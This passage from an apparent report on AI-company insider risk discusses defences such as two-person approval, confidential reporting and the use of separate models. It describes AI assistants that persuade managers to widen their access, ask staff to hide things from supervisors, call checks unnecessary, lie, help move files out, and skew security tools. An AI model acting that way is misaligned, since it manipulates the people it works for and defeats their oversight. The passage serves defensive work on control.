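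Aftercare also fails if people hide their troubles. An employee who expects to lose her access if she admits to strain has good reason to tell only the assistant, which she thinks won't judge her. The counsellor should therefore have no say over her access and should keep what she says private unless she describes an immediate danger.

### Separation of duties and confidential reporting

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. One employee might request a transfer, another approve it and a third carry it out. Two-person approval applies the same principle to a single decision. Both restrict access, so they work even if the company hasn't detected an employee's attachment to an AI. When employees' risks are independent, a second approver cuts the chance of an improper transfer to about a tenth of what it was. That estimate doesn't depend on psychological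 assumptions, which makes separation of duties the best-supported defence against a single employee who is loyal to the AI.

Companies that split access between employees can undo the split by accident. People who change jobs often keep their old permissions (privilege creep), and after a few moves one person may hold permissions that were meant to be kept separate. Martin and Mercer warn that an AI could gain permissions in a similar way, by persuading a manager that it can't do its work without more access. A manager who was fond of the assistant would find it easy to agree, so someone who doesn't work with the assistant should decide. Martin and Mercer add that access controls always have gaps, and a determined insider can usually find a way round them.

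Confidential reporting lets staff raise a concern about a colleague without the colleague finding out. It can still stop the attack after the engineer has agreed to the favour but before the files have gone. One alert person can change the outcome, as the student did in the Mythos 5 attack. At an AI company, the channel should also take reports about AI assistants. Any request from an assistant to keep something from a supervisor would be worth reporting, even if the employee refused.

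An employee who is attached to her AI assistant may keep quiet if she expects a report to get it retired. The company could promise to investigate before withdrawing the model, although it couldn't promise to keep a dangerous one. Some organisations also advertise their monitoring so that employees tempted to misuse their access expect to get caught. That might deter someone who was wavering, but it would have done little to stop Lemoine, who acted openly.

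These measures are based more on customary practice than on experiments. Martin and Mercer call personnel security "immature and somewhat neglected" compared with cyber security, and say that the evidence for many of its policies is limited.

### Rules for staff who work closely with one model

An employee who spends all day with one model needs some rules beyond ordinary personnel security. The most useful is probably to confirm any unusual request through another channel. If the assistant says a check is unnecessary or a colleague has already done it, the employee would ask a person before acting. This weakens the influence link, and it would work for an employee who trusts the assistant too much as well as one who loves it.

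The rule has to stay in force even after the assistant has been right for months. Martin and Mercer point out that people may over-trust a model that is nearly always accurate, and could then miss one very damaging lie. A company could have staff fully recheck a random share of the assistant's work, whatever its record. A fixed procedure also helps someone who starts to doubt her own judgement, as the student did during that attack.

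Companies could also move staff to a different model every few months, though nobody seems to have tested this. In the British trial people became measurably attached within four weeks, so a change every six months would come late, and it could cause the kind of distress that users felt when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The company would also lose expertise, since someone who has worked with a model for a year is more likely to notice when it behaves oddly. A less disruptive rule is that nobody who works with a model every day should decide alone when to retire it.

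### Laws on AI companions

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The reminders come every three hours, and users who can show that a violation injured them can sue (TechInformed, *California passes SB 243, first child safety rules for AI chatbots*). New York also has a companion chatbot law, but *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum) identifies California's as the first with protections tailored to minors.

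California went further in 2026. The state Assembly passed a follow-up bill, SB 1119, on 31 August (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). The bill would make operators assess the risks to children every year and undergo an independent audit (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). On 10 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child-protection laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

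China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft covers adults as well as children. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, step in when someone shows signs of dependence, and make it easy to leave. The draft would also bar them from designing a service to replace people's social lives. These provisions address the causes of attachment more directly than SB 243's do, and the requirement to make leaving easy would address the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.

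These measures protect users' welfare and affect insider risk only indirectly. SB 243 exempts bots that a business uses only for its own operations, internal research or technical assistance, which probably includes the engineer's assistant. Most of the Californian protections are for children. The laws might do more to limit mass resistance to a shutdown, because fewer strongly attached users would mean a smaller protest. They could also help an employee whose attachment began with a companion app at home. No study has shown that any of these laws reduces attachment.

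### Senior staff and shared models

Most of these defences assume that the attached person is an ordinary employee and that their colleagues are not attached. The table shows what happens when either assumption fails.

| Defence | If the attached person is senior | If all staff use the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer, work-only assistant | Fails if she can exempt herself | Still helps, and reaches everyone at once |
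| Vetting | Still misses bonds that form later | Still misses bonds that form later |
| Aftercare | Weak, since few colleagues would question her | Still helps if people provide it |
| Two-person approval | Fails if the second approver answers to her | Adds little if the model has won over several people |
| Confidential reporting | Fails if reports end up with her or her allies | Weaker, but one honest report could expose every approach |
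| Confirming requests with a person | Fails if her staff simply agree with her | Fails if that person relied on the same model |

A senior employee can order the transfer, change the rule that forbids it or tell the security team to drop an inquiry, all without having to ask for favours. Martin and Mercer list authority over others among the things that make insiders more dangerous than outsiders. To guard against her, a company needs approvers outside her chain of command, software that no single person can override, and a reporting channel that leads to the board or an outside body. A founder who controls the board could defeat even these, which leaves regulators as the remaining check.

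A shared model causes a different problem, because the people who are supposed to check one another have all been taking advice from it. Martin and Mercer recommend that security teams explore AI tools for vetting and for spotting unusual behaviour. This can make the problem worse if the tools run on the same model that staff have grown fond of, because the model's output then affects who looks suspicious.

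Using two models would help. In the earlier example of strongly linked risks, a second approver removed almost none of the 1 percent risk that came from a shared model. Suppose instead that the two approvers had to come from groups that used different models, each with a 1 percent chance of having both a hidden aim and a method that works. If the models' faults were unrelated, the chance that both had gone wrong would be:

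0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

The real benefit would be smaller, because companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models share some faults. But they don't all fail together, as their very different attack rates in the simulations after the July incident showed. A company could also choose some approvers who use no assistant. They would work more slowly, and they would have to read the original request, since a colleague's summary might be the assistant's own account of why the transfer was safe.
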